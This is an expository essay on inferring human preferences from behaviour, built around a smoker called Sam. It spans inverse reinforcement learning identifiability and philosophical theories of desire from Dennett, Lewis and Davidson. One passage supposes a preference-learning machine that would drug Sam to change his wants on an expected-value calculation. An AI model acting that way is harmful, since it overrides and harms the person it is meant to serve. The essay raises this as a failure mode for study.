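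Rohin Shah, who had earlier argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function, thought the comparison with physics failed at a different point. Someone who only wants predictions can use any pair that fits, in physics or psychology. How the pair is split matters for counterfactual questions about what would have happened if something had been different. Kokotajlo's example was whether posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have led to a launch. If the "law" is just a list of actual events, changing the initial conditions does not change the outcome, so the answer would be no.

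Helping Sam also involves a counterfactual question: what would he do if he kept his wants but planned better? To answer it, a helper has to hold *R* fixed and replace *p*. With the craving pair, a better planner uses the patches, but with the indifferent pair it has no reason to prefer any action over another.

Shah expected that if a simple theory of physics answered counterfactual questions, it would be because the world works by simple laws that hold whatever the starting conditions. But he would have been astonished to find that people's behaviour comes from trying to maximise a reward function in their heads. A physicist can also check that a law stays the same by dropping a ball from many heights, whereas nobody can give Sam a different reward function and see what his planner does with it.

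Kokotajlo suggested that if simplicity can't rule out the reversed signs, it must be equally useless elsewhere, since we can add cancelling twists to any theory. This does happen in physics, where theories would be just as simple and make the same predictions if physicists had called electrons positive and protons negative. Physicists can choose either convention, but it matters a great deal to Sam whether his helper has the sign right.

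Kokotajlo's reply refutes the claim that simplicity must favour a degenerate pair, but it doesn't show that simplicity favours the right one, and he suspected that simplicity wouldn't. He expected better theories of the mind to explain behaviour with many components that don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward. People would then have to debate which components a machine should be faithful to and which it should improve on.

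### The donor

As a test case, Kokotajlo described a man who says he cares about the poor but gives little, gives where people can see, and gives to charities that achieve little. He may want to help but have several weaknesses that explain these failings. Or he may want other people, and himself, to believe that he wants to help. Suppose both explanations fit his behavior equally well, but the second is much shorter.

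Many people would conclude that the man doesn't really care about the poor. If that conclusion is justified, and they reach it because it is the simpler explanation, then simplicity does seem to identify someone's wants in this case. Kokotajlo didn't think the case was a counterexample to relying on simplicity, though he was open to changing his mind.

But a third explanation is that the donor wants to seem selfish and is hopeless at it. This is the second explanation with the goal and the skill both reversed, so it is about as short, and its length can't be why nobody takes it seriously. People must already assume that the donor is at least moderately good at getting what he wants, and use simplicity to choose among the remaining explanations.

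Sam's case also casts doubt on whether people follow simplicity even then. If the cigarettes model, with an added wish to please his doctor, were shorter than the craving model, many people would still hesitate to accept it, though they accept its counterpart for the donor. They may know from other evidence that nicotine is addictive, and they may think smoking is bad for him whatever his behaviour suggests.

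### Assumptions that people share

People routinely judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share normative assumptions that they don't learn from observing behaviour.

Armstrong later suggested that people have similar mental machinery for reading one another. Someone who watches Sam hesitate over a bin probably infers something close to what Sam would say about himself. The right pair seems simple to a person with this machinery, but a programmer would need a very long program to write the machinery out in full.

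This explains how ordinary judgements about wants can be reliable even though Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is true. These judgements are likely to be less reliable for people in very unfamiliar circumstances, or for beings unlike humans. Programmers can also add such judgements to a system without noticing. Armstrong's example was a team that trains a clickbait detector by collecting headlines that people click on but wouldn't really want to read. Because the team chooses the headlines, the data already include its judgement about what readers want.

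Evidence about how a person's brain reaches a decision might also help show what they want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it calls when its estimated chance of winning is above or below one half. But that works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" actually represents that chance, and the parts of Alice's brain aren't labelled at all.

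A machine without such assumptions may also fail to distinguish persuading someone from overriding their wants. A complete policy includes what Sam would do if drugged into craving a particular brand. He might then be rationally pursuing new wants, or he might have the same wants but no longer be able to act on them. Suppose the machine gives the first reading a 1% probability. If it leaves Sam alone, he gets 5 points. If it drugs him, he gets 1,000 points on the first reading and none on the second, for an expected 10 points. The machine would therefore drug him, despite assigning a 99% probability to the reading on which this is bad for him.

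### Learning biases from data

Researchers who infer wants from behaviour have to restrict the planner somehow. Evans and colleagues specified particular biases in advance, such as hyperbolic discounting, so their method can't identify a bias they left out.

Another option is to learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe early work that starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's behaviour, or trains a planner on examples with known rewards. For instance, researchers could watch Sam play games for money, learn what mistakes he makes, and use the resulting planner to interpret his smoking. They would have to assume that he wants only the money when he plays, and that he plans the same way when he craves a cigarette. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that a 2019 study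 that learned the planner and the reward in separate steps ran into significant practical difficulties.

People also change as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for learning people's errors assume a fixed policy. Someone trying patches for the first time may throw them away on Monday and use them on Friday because she has learned how they work. A method that assumes a fixed policy could treat the change as noise or as two conflicting wants.

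Some researchers restrict the possible goals instead. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) notes that Bayesian methods for inferring goals from plans usually consider a finite set of goals or simple symbolic ones. If the set contains "quit smoking" and "enjoy smoking" but not "do whatever Sam does", the greedy pair can't arise. The paper's own method searches over open-ended programs, which can describe far more goals, so it relies more on its model of how people plan.

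An observer may also be wrong about people's beliefs. Sam might bin the patches because he thinks they don't work. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) goes beyond rewards and studies what we can infer about an agent's whole model of the world from its behaviour. Different world models can fit the same behaviour but imply different actions when conditions change.

### What remains uncertain when the planner is known

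Assuming a planner greatly reduces the uncertainty about the reward function but does not fully determine it. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and a longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate studied the three planners that researchers assume most often. An optimal planner always takes a best action. A noisily rational planner takes better actions more often than worse ones. A maximum-entropy planner pursues reward but also gets a bonus for varied behaviour, which makes it less likely to rely on plans that a small slip would ruin.

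| Assumed planner | What behaviour reveals if the assumption is true | Errors in the assumption that do no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Which policies are best | None |
| Noisily rational | How all policies rank | The amount of noise |
| Maximum-entropy | How all policies rank | The size of the bonus for varied behaviour |

An observer who needs only the best policies, not a ranking of all policies, can tolerate larger errors in the noisily rational model. She will still find the best policies if the person takes every action sometimes and takes the best action most often in every situation. But if the craving model is right, Sam most often takes the worse action, so an observer who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that smoking is good for him.

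The rankings also hold only for the environment in which the observer learned the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains one source of uncertainty that remains however much data she has. Let γ be the discount factor, meaning that a point one step from now is worth γ points today. Give each situation *s* an arbitrary value Φ(*s*), and each time the person moves from *s* to *s*′, add

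γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward. Over a long sequence of moves, each bonus for arriving somewhere cancels the later penalty for leaving. Only −Φ(starting situation) remains, and that is the same whatever the person does. The new reward function therefore leads to the same behaviour as the old one.

The cancellation depends on using the right discount factor. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, home has a value of 10, and every other situation has a value of 0. Sam gets 9 extra points for arriving home and loses 10 when he leaves one step later. Discounted to the time he arrives, that loss is 9, so it cancels the gain. If a machine uses the same rewards with a discount factor of 0.8, the discounted loss is only 8, so each visit home appears to be worth an extra point. If home had a value of 10,000, each visit would appear to be worth an extra 1,000 points.

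In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct results. But in their 2024 analysis, they couldn't guarantee an error below 0.5, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, however close the assumed discount factor was to the true one. The same was true for small errors about what actions lead to.

These are worst-case results, and some of the worst cases are easy to dismiss. Hardly anyone believes that Sam gets thousands of points for arriving home and loses them all when he leaves, so a preference for simple rewards does help here. Skalse and Abate similarly suggested that an observer could do better if she knew that the true reward was likely to be sparse, with most actions scoring zero. If only one kind of event has any reward, an error in the discount factor doesn't change which policies are best.

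Simplicity is less useful for choosing between two plausible rewards that differ only in the values they assign to outcomes. Suppose smoking makes Sam cough half the time. He might lose 2 points whenever he coughs, or lose 1 point whenever he smokes because he dislikes the taste. Either way, he loses an average of 1 point per cigarette, so he behaves the same. With a new cigarette that causes coughing only 10% of the time, he would lose an average of 0.2 points in the first case and still lose 1 point in the second. A helper who had watched him smoke only the old kind couldn't tell whether the new one would be better for him.

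She could find out by watching him in both environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that sufficiently varied environments let an observer apply what she has learned to new ones, even if she can't identify the reward completely. Because recovering the exact reward can be impossible, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward function that approximately preserves how a player responds to an opponent. This is enough to predict the player's moves, but not necessarily to learn what would be good for the player.

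Observing behavior in more environments can't resolve the uncertainty about the planner. Since (−*p*)(−*R*) equals *p*(*R*) in every environment, a Sam who wants to quit smoking but often fails behaves exactly like a Sam who wants to smoke but often fails to.

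## What makes an attribution of wants correct

There may be a fact about what Sam wants even if nobody can discover it just by watching him, and philosophers of mind have tried to explain what that fact would consist in. Daniel Dennett's answer was roughly that Sam wants to quit if we can predict his behavior better by supposing that he does. Donald Davidson and David Lewis thought that a correct account of Sam's wants also has to portray him as reasonable.

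### Dennett's stances

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works out what the thing consists of and applies the laws of physics, as a cook does when she predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed, which is how we know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

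The intentional stance is very useful for predicting people. A chess player may have 36 legal moves, perhaps six of them reasonable. An opponent who assumes that she wants to win can ignore the other 30, which removes about 2.6 bits of uncertainty if the six are equally likely. Dennett concluded that anything for which this strategy yields many reliable predictions really has beliefs and desires. Steiner's competent preferences must pass a similar test.

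The obvious objection is that the strategy seems to work on everything. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room. If we say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it won't move. But we already knew it wouldn't move, and we chose the belief and the desire to match. The supposed want to obey the laws of physics adds nothing to our predictions for the same reason.

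### The Martians

Robert Nozick raised a harder objection. Suppose Martians could predict everything we do from the motion of our particles. They wouldn't need to attribute wants to us, any more than an engineer needs to attribute them to a thermostat. It seems to follow that we have wants only from the point of view of observers who can't make such predictions.

Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict each movement of his fingers as he dials. But the effect on the market would have been the same if he had moved his fingers in any of countless other ways, or if another broker had made the call. Unless the Martians see that all these movements are ways of ordering 500 shares, they miss a pattern they could use to make further predictions.

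He also imagined a contest in which a Martian and a human both hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating the path of every vehicle that might have hit the car on the way, and it cannot explain how the human succeeded without doing this.

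This explains how Sam can want nicotine even though a perfect physicist never needs to mention that want. An observer can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it would work on Sam is objective. He'll buy cigarettes from whichever shop is open, with cash or a card, and a physicist who doesn't group these actions together misses what they have in common.

### Two patterns in the same data

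In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett used description length to explain what makes a pattern real. He printed frames of 900 dots, each made by repeating ten black dots and ten white ones and then adding random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the repeated sequence and listing the errors takes fewer, unless there are too many errors. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has found that description.

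More than one pattern can pass this test. Suppose Jones bets on the colour of each dot using the blocks alone, and is wrong a quarter of the time. Brown has found a complicated order in what Jones treats as random errors, and is wrong one time in 20. Recording the exceptions would take about 730 bits for Jones and 258 for Brown, so Jones has the shorter description overall if Brown's rule takes over 472 bits more to state than his. Dennett counted both patterns as real because both men will get rich. He based the choice between them on how quickly we can apply each one, how dangerous mistakes are and how much calculation we can do, rather than on the length of the description.

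Jones and Brown then interpret a woman called Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires mostly agree, and they predict her behavior equally well over the years. But Brown's account implies that she will kill herself, and Jones's implies that she won't. According to Dennett, even if she does, this need not show that Brown was right all along. Jones can treat his failed prediction as one of the errors he expected to make, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. There may be no deeper fact about which account describes what she really believed and wanted.

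A count of correct predictions gives both mistakes the same weight. That may satisfy a gambler, who can make up for one lost bet with another, but Ella's friends would much rather be wrong about the lobster. Two equally predictive accounts of a person can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are for helping her.

Sam may be another case with no definite answer. Dennett thought that when people deceive themselves or seem to contradict themselves, even mildly, the intentional stance gives no clear answer and there is no fact about exactly what they want. He also warned that language can make desires look more precise than they are. If a customer asks for baked beans and the waiter asks how many, any number she gives will be more specific than what she wanted. Sam might likewise tell his doctor he wants to quit by June, when he had only a vague wish to smoke less.

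### The desires a person ought to have

Dennett tests attributions by how well they predict behavior, but in the intentional stance he has us attribute the desires that a thing *ought* to have. For people, he starts with survival, freedom from pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. He also has us assume that people want whatever they believe is good for them, and he requires a special explanation before we attribute a bizarre or harmful desire. We start by assuming perfect rationality and lower our estimate only as far as the evidence requires.

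These assumptions rule out some interpretations that we can't rule out by testing their predictions. For example, someone could claim that Sam wants to starve but always fails and eats three meals a day instead. This predicts his meals as well as the claim that he wants food. Evolution doesn't rule it out either, because creatures that tried to starve and always failed would have survived just as well as creatures that tried to eat. We reject it because we began by assuming that Sam wants food and is fairly good at getting it.

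### Lewis on Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave these assumptions a much larger role. He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the history of each particle in his body and what would have happened if things had gone differently. From these facts, we have to work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts make it true that Karl wants one thing rather than another. He wasn't proposing a method for real investigators.

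He answered that the correct interpretation is the one that best satisfies several principles drawn from our ordinary understanding of people. Under the rationalisation principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, each action should have the highest expected utility of those available to him. Under the principle of charity, Karl should believe what he ought to believe and desire what he ought to desire.

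Lewis was building on Davidson, who wanted to interpret each person as "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson argued that an interpreter has to work out what people mean and what they believe at the same time. If Sam says "these patches are rubbish", we can't tell what he believes until we know what he means by "rubbish", and we can't learn that from his remarks without some idea of what he believes. If we assume that most of his beliefs are true, we can begin to work out what he means.

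Beliefs and desires are tangled together in a similar way. Suppose Sam thinks a box of patches has a 50% chance of working. Using them is worth 2 points to him if they work and −1 if they don't, because they itch. His expected gain is

0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5,

so he tries them. Now suppose he thinks the chance is only 20%, but using them is worth 5 points if they work and −0.625 if they don't. His expected gain is

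0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5,

so he tries them in this case too.

New evidence won't help us tell the two Sams apart, because both will use the patches whenever the probability of seeing that evidence if the patches work is more than half its probability if they don't. We can make all their other choices match too by multiplying everything at stake by 2.5 if the patches work and by 0.625 if they don't. The same problem arose with the customer buying insurance, who might be overestimating a risk or might just strongly dislike it.

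We can break the tie with the principle of charity. If Sam has read a trustworthy leaflet that gives the chance as 50%, he ought to believe it. We should then choose the first interpretation, from which we can also infer how much he wants to quit.

### The saucer of mud

In later work, including *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis divided his principles into two groups. Principles of fit connect a person's beliefs and desires to their evidence and actions (Elliott 2023, *Radical Misinterpretation*). Lewis expected many rival interpretations to satisfy these principles, so he added principles of humanity, which favour the attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived that person's life.

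The principles of humanity limit what people can want for its own sake. Elliott gives the example of a basic desire to live a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live an even number of weeks. If Sam knows he was born on a Tuesday, he would behave the same whether he had this desire or an ordinary desire for a long life. We attribute the ordinary desire to him because the other is absurd.

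Lewis's best-known example came from Elizabeth Anscombe. In *Intention* (1957), she suggested going up to someone and saying "I want a saucer of mud". The listener would probably ask what for, and would have trouble taking the speaker seriously if he answered that he just wanted it. In a passage that Elliott quotes, Lewis agreed that such a craving would be "unintelligible" unless the mud was a means to something else. Wanting mud for a pot plant, for example, would be intelligible.

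We can apply Lewis's requirements to the Sam who buys patches at the pharmacy and throws them away at home. The table shows the five planner-reward pairs that fit this behaviour equally well.

| Pair | What Sam wants | Where he does what is best by his own wants |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing | Both places, since nothing is better or worse |
| Greedy | To buy patches and throw them away | Both places |
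| Anti-greedy | To walk past patches in shops but use any at home | Neither place |
| Craving | To buy patches and use them | The pharmacy |
| Reversed craving | To avoid patches altogether | Home |

On rationality alone, the indifferent and greedy pairs do best. Both do very badly on charity, the indifferent pair because people do want things, and the greedy pair because wanting to buy patches only to bin them is like wanting a saucer of mud. The anti-greedy Sam is neither rational nor reasonable. The craving pair and its reverse are equally rational, since in each Sam acts sensibly in one place out of two. The craving pair is the more charitable of these two, provided Sam has more reason to want to quit than to avoid patches.

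Robert Williams defends a descendant of Lewis's theory in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). He too requires more than consistency. On his view, a correct interpretation shows a person responding to the reasons they actually have. The greedy Sam is consistent, but it's hard to see what reason he could have for his shopping.

On these theories, some view about what people have reason to want is part of what defines a want, so we can't find out what Sam wants without relying on a view about what is worth wanting. This would explain why Armstrong and Mindermann couldn't derive wants from behaviour and simplicity alone. It doesn't follow that Sam is better off whenever he gets what he wants. Whether he is depends on a theory of what is good for people.

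### Whose view of what is reasonable?

An interpreter who asks what Karl ought to want will answer with her own opinion. Lewis anticipated this objection and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" That is a good answer for someone who has to interpret Karl today, but it doesn't explain what makes her interpretation correct.

Suppose Sam's doctor thinks health matters more than almost anything, while his friend thinks a shorter life with cigarettes is a sensible choice. Applying charity, the doctor will choose the craving pair and the friend may choose its reverse. If "ought" means "ought in the interpreter's opinion", both are correct, and what Sam wants depends on who is interpreting him. If it means what Sam has reason to want, one of them may be mistaken, but they would have to answer a difficult question about reasons before they could determine what he wants.

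Lewis softened the principle by letting Karl's desires differ from ours when his circumstances do. We should look for a single set of basic values that would roughly produce both our desires, given our beliefs, and Karl's desires, given his beliefs. Someone who refuses medicine because he thinks it's poison cares about his health as much as we do. Lewis also allowed that training can change basic values to some extent, so Karl might have learned to like raw eel.

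This makes charity more plausible, but it can still mislead the doctor. She could assume Sam shares her concern for health and explain his smoking by supposing he thinks the damage is already done. But Sam may know the risks and not mind them much. Evidence about his beliefs could correct her, so she can't project whatever she likes onto him.

According to Elliott, the principles of humanity serve mainly to choose between interpretations that fit equally well. Lewis expected many such ties, even for people who consistently pursue the same things. A man born on a Tuesday who always looks after his health could have either an ordinary desire for a long life or the absurd one about Mondays. In Sam's case, though, the greedy pair fits his behaviour better than the craving pair does, in Lewis's sense, because it makes everything he does rational. An interpreter who prefers the craving pair has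 to let reasonableness outweigh fit, and Lewis never spelled out his principles fully enough to settle when that is allowed.

Lewis accepted that such cases might have no single answer, because different interpretations may compromise between the principles in different ways. He suggested the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could satisfy every principle perfectly and still differ on what Karl believes and wants. If someone proved that they could, he wrote, it would only show that we had not yet found all the principles. He called this a credo and gave no independent argument for it.

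### Bad desires and strange ones

The principle of charity seems hard to apply to cruel people. If we must interpret everyone as loving the good, we may have to say that a torturer wrongly believes his victims deserve to suffer. Some torturers do believe this, but others just enjoy making people suffer.

McGinn (1986) made a related objection about beliefs in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*. He argued that if being interpretable guaranteed that our beliefs were mostly true, traditional sceptical worries about the external world would not arise, which is absurd. We could say something similar about desires, since a person can seriously wonder whether most of what they want is bad, and a theory of interpretation shouldn't be enough to rule out that possibility.

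Lewis's later principles avoid much of this difficulty because they require desires to be intelligible rather than good. Revenge, power and the enjoyment of someone's fear are all intelligible aims, however bad they are. The principles are also only presumptions, so strong enough evidence can override them.

Strange desires are a better test of the principle. Some people crave earth, which doctors class as a form of pica. A woman with this craving may say that she loves the taste and the smell of soil after rain. Her answer gives a reason for wanting mud and makes the craving intelligible to people who don't share it. An interpreter who assumed that nobody could want mud would have missed this, so the principle works only if interpreters ask before they rule a desire out.

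In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) allowed more readily that an unusual person can have a want without its usual effects. He compared Karl to a pocket calculator. In a particular model of calculator, a certain state of the hardware means that a certain number is stored in register 17. If a defect in one calculator stops that state from having its usual effects, we still say that the number is in register 17, because that is what the state means in calculators of that kind. Karl might likewise want fame, even if nothing he does suggests it, because he is in the state that amounts to wanting fame in most people.

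On this view, Sam could want to quit even if the want had little effect on him, as long as he was in the state that usually leads people to quit. The answer may depend on which kind he belongs to, since the same state may lead most people to quit but have little effect on most heavy smokers. Lewis admitted that it may be unclear which kind to use, and that Karl's attitudes would then be partly indeterminate. His solution also works only for exceptions, because if nearly everyone in that state went on smoking, it would not be a desire to quit.

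### Armstrong's preference stance

Stuart Armstrong, who had shown with Mindermann how little behaviour reveals about wants, drew a more sceptical conclusion in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. He held that "Sam prefers to quit" is an interpretation we choose for some purpose, not a fact about the world. Dennett's purpose was to predict people, while Armstrong wanted to find out what they prefer in order to satisfy it, an approach he called the preference stance. He argued that an interpretation can be good for one purpose and bad for the other.

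People tend to overlook the difference between working out what someone wants and predicting what they will do, because they use empathy for both. Armstrong suggested that our goals, our ideas about our goals and our ability to predict one another evolved together, so guessing what someone wants also helps us guess what they will do. Empathy therefore feels like a simple theory of people, just as "Thor is angry" once felt like a simple theory of lightning. A machine without human instincts could learn to predict us perfectly and conclude that we are fully rational, and Armstrong thinks that conclusion would not be wrong.

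A commenter called Veedrac disagreed with Armstrong and compared preferences to temperature. We can assign numbers to temperatures in many ways. Anders Celsius's original scale, from 1742, put boiling water at 0 and freezing water at 100, so a machine programmed to maximise the reading on his thermometer would cool the room. But some rooms are hotter than others whichever scale we use. Veedrac thought Armstrong had shown only that the numbers in a reward function are arbitrary, and that the preferences they are supposed to measure could still be real.

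Lewis too treated the zero and the unit of desire as arbitrary. The comparison with temperature also helps us detect some cases where we have someone's wants reversed. Physicists can tell which end of a scale is hot because heat flows from hotter things to colder ones. Similarly, part of what we mean by "wanting" something is tending to pursue it when we think we can get it. If someone supposedly wants to be ill but expertly avoids illness at every opportunity, we most likely have the scale upside down.

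But the rival accounts of Sam differ in more than their scales. Fahrenheit and Celsius always rank two rooms the same way, while the greedy and craving pairs give opposite answers about whether Sam is better off using his patches or throwing them away. Dennett had made a similar objection to Davidson, who also compared rival interpretations to temperature scales. Dennett argued that two interpretations of Ella could differ on something as important as whether she would kill herself.

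Veedrac also had an argument that didn't depend on scales. Liking something is an emotional state, so there is an objective sense in which people like things. An observer who fully understood feelings would surely see that people prefer a happy life to one of pure agony. The argument is strong when the choice is between happiness and agony, but weaker for Sam, who enjoys his cigarettes and is ashamed of them afterwards, because the observer would still need to know how much each feeling counts towards what he wants.

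Armstrong still denied that an outside observer would find any specific set of preferences in us, but this didn't trouble him much, because people can define their preferences well enough using empathy and self-reflection. Lewis would probably have said that an observer who ignores the principles of interpretation isn't talking about preferences at all. But both would agree that someone has to give a machine those principles. Armstrong proposed giving it something like human empathy, so that it would separate Sam's wants from his mistakes as people do.

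## Desires, informed desires and lists of human goods

Even if everyone agreed on what Sam wants, his friend would still have to decide whether that gives her a reason to help him get it. In 1993 the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees that is off, but not in order to hear anything. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that the man's behaviour isn't a reflex, because it depends on what he believes. In their version, he'll enter a room if he thinks there are radios inside, but not if he thinks they are wired with explosives. He takes no pleasure in turning radios on and doesn't feel drawn to it.

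This man is easy to model. "He wants radios to be on" takes few bits to state and predicts what he does in kitchens, offices and shops, so it should do well on Steiner's measure of competence. But Quinn thought the man had no reason at all to turn on a radio, even when nothing counted against it. A friend who gave him a crate of switched-off radios could correctly predict that he would turn them on, but would be wrong to think the gift was good for him.

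Philosophers disagree about what the man lacks. Quinn thought he would need to believe that turning on radios leads to something good or away from something bad. Smithies and Weiss think feeling attracted to turning them on would be enough. On their view, even a man with a yen to drink a can of paint has some reason to drink it, although he has a much stronger reason not to if he knows it will make him sick. Jonathan Dancy objects that wanting to do something silly doesn't make it any less silly. Drai defends the opposing view that desires do bear on what we should do.

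Part of this dispute is about the word "reason". Smithies and Weiss ask what it is rational for someone to do given the information he has. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man wants gin and has good grounds for thinking his glass contains it, but the glass contains petrol. It is rational for him to drink it, but a friend who knows about the petrol should stop him. So even if feeling attracted to radios would give a man a reason to turn them on, we'd need a further argument that it gave his friend a reason to help.

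### Wanting without liking

The radio man is invented, but addiction may produce something close to his condition. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge argue that wanting a thing and liking it depend on different processes in the brain. Liking is the pleasure the thing gives. Their term "wanting" refers to a pull that makes a thing stand out and prompts people to go after it. According to *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder*, this pull can be unconscious and need not involve pleasure or a goal.

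In some of Berridge and Robinson's best-known experiments, rats lost nearly all the dopamine in parts of the brain involved in seeking food. The rats stopped feeding themselves, but they still licked their lips as healthy rats do when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* describes the theory that came out of this work, in which wanting depends on large, robust systems that use dopamine, while liking depends on smaller, more fragile ones that can work without it.

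Repeated drug use sensitises the systems that produce wanting. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* gives addiction as the most prominent case of wanting without enjoyment, since an addict can want a drug intensely long after it has stopped giving pleasure. If Sam's smoking works this way, the sight of his lighter may make him want a cigarette more each year while he enjoys smoking less.

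The noisy-choice formula would treat this as Sam wanting cigarettes more. When he smokes nine days in ten and β is 1, smoking scores about 2.2 points above abstaining. If the pull grows until he smokes 99 days in 100, the gap rises to about 4.6, even if he no longer gets any pleasure from smoking.

Some researchers doubt that the split is so clear. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, calls it an "apparent" dissociation. In his theory, whatever makes something a reward explains both the motivation to seek it and the emotion felt on getting it. But he accepts that learned responses to cues contribute to addiction. The argument about Sam depends only on that point, because a learned response to a lighter can predict his smoking whether or not smoking does him any good.

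But Sam's friend shouldn't ignore his cravings. An unsatisfied craving can be miserable, and relief from misery is worth something. To separate that relief from the desire itself, Derek Parfit imagined in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offering someone an addictive drug that gives no pleasure and does no harm. The person would wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for an injection. The desire would become painful only if it went unsatisfied for an hour, and the drug would never run out.

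Over 40 years, that person would satisfy about 14,600 extremely strong desires. Most people would turn the drug down, though it would greatly improve their lives if satisfying more desires always made a life go better. Parfit suggested that a desire theorist could count only global desires, which are about a large part of one's life or the whole of it. Most people have a global desire not to be addicted to anything. Sam's wish to be a non-smoker is also global, but it would add little to a model that has to predict only his next cigarette.

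### What an informed person would want

Global desires can rest on mistakes too. Someone might want above all to become a lawyer because she has a false idea of what lawyers do all day. Several philosophers have therefore proposed that what is good for a person is what she would want if she were informed and reasoned well.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive cognitive psychotherapy, his term for a process in which a person repeatedly and vividly considers all the relevant information at times when it could make a difference. Brandt wanted the process to be free of values, so he ruled out moral language, rewards, punishments and the influence of a prestigious therapist. If Sam still wanted to smoke after this process, Brandt would call his desire rational.

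In his 1986 version, Peter Railton adds a step by asking what the informed person would want for their uninformed self, because the two have different needs. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. If Lonnie knew everything about his condition and made no errors in reasoning, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's account that is what is good for him. Similarly, an informed Sam has no use for a leaflet about patches, but he might want the actual Sam to read one.

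These accounts are attractive because they correct Lonnie without imposing anyone else's goals on him, since he already wanted to feel better. But they don't obviously deal with the radio man, who knows as much about radios as he needs to. John Rawls had described a similar character in 1971, an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. If neither man has made a mistake, learning more facts may not change what either wants. An informed radio man might still want his actual self to be rid of the habit, but the theory doesn't guarantee that he would.

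David Sobel (1994) questioned whether anyone could be informed in the way these theories require. To compare lives fairly, a person would have to know what it is like to live each one. Part of the experience of Amish life may be never having known the alternatives, and someone who remembers years in a big city can't have that experience. Perhaps a person could live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that anyone who suddenly remembered so many lives could weigh them properly.

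Connie Rosati (1995) argued that so much information would also change the person who received it. How Sam reacts to a fact depends on his character, which would hardly survive living through every life open to him. The resulting adviser might have so little in common with Sam that Sam would have no reason to care about his advice. Sobel also worried that the adviser might see Sam's limited life as we would see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that Sam would be better off dead.

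Defenders of informed-desire theories can require less information. To advise Sam about nicotine patches, someone needs to know how often they work, how withdrawal feels and what Sam cares about. People who have smoked and quit already know much of this, and they don't need to have been Amish as well. Railton's adviser also doesn't have to share Sam's tastes, as long as he takes them into account.

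The brain-injury worry is harder to answer. We can't require the adviser to care about what is good for Sam, because that is what the theory was supposed to define. Railton instead asks what the adviser would want if he were about to be in Sam's position. This gives him a stake in Sam's life, but he might still dread losing most of what he knows. A defender of the theory could tell him to ignore that loss, but would then need a way to decide which of his reactions count.

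### What idealisation costs

Suppose an informed Sam would want his actual self to stop smoking. If a model predicts Sam's behavior from that desire and gives him a 90% chance of abstaining each day, it needs about 300 bits to record his 100 days. A model that treats each day as a fair coin flip needs 100 bits, and the constant model needs 46.9.

We could repair the forecast by adding a second part to the model that describes how far Sam falls short of what he would want if informed. The two parts together could predict as well as the constant model, but all the improvement would come from the second part. The idealised want would contribute only if it helped predict something else, such as how Sam behaves after reading about the risks of smoking. It probably wouldn't help much with most smokers, since they already know that smoking is dangerous.

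Idealisation also needs more normative assumptions than Brandt hoped. In principle, we could find out by experiment which of Sam's desires would survive his therapy. But an experiment couldn't show that the surviving desires are the ones worth satisfying, or which version of the therapy to use. We might make Sam watch films of lung surgery every evening for a month, or films of cheerful 90-year-olds who have smoked all their lives. Both could be accurate. A month of films about digestion might put him off eating with friends, but we wouldn't conclude that dinner with friends is bad for him.

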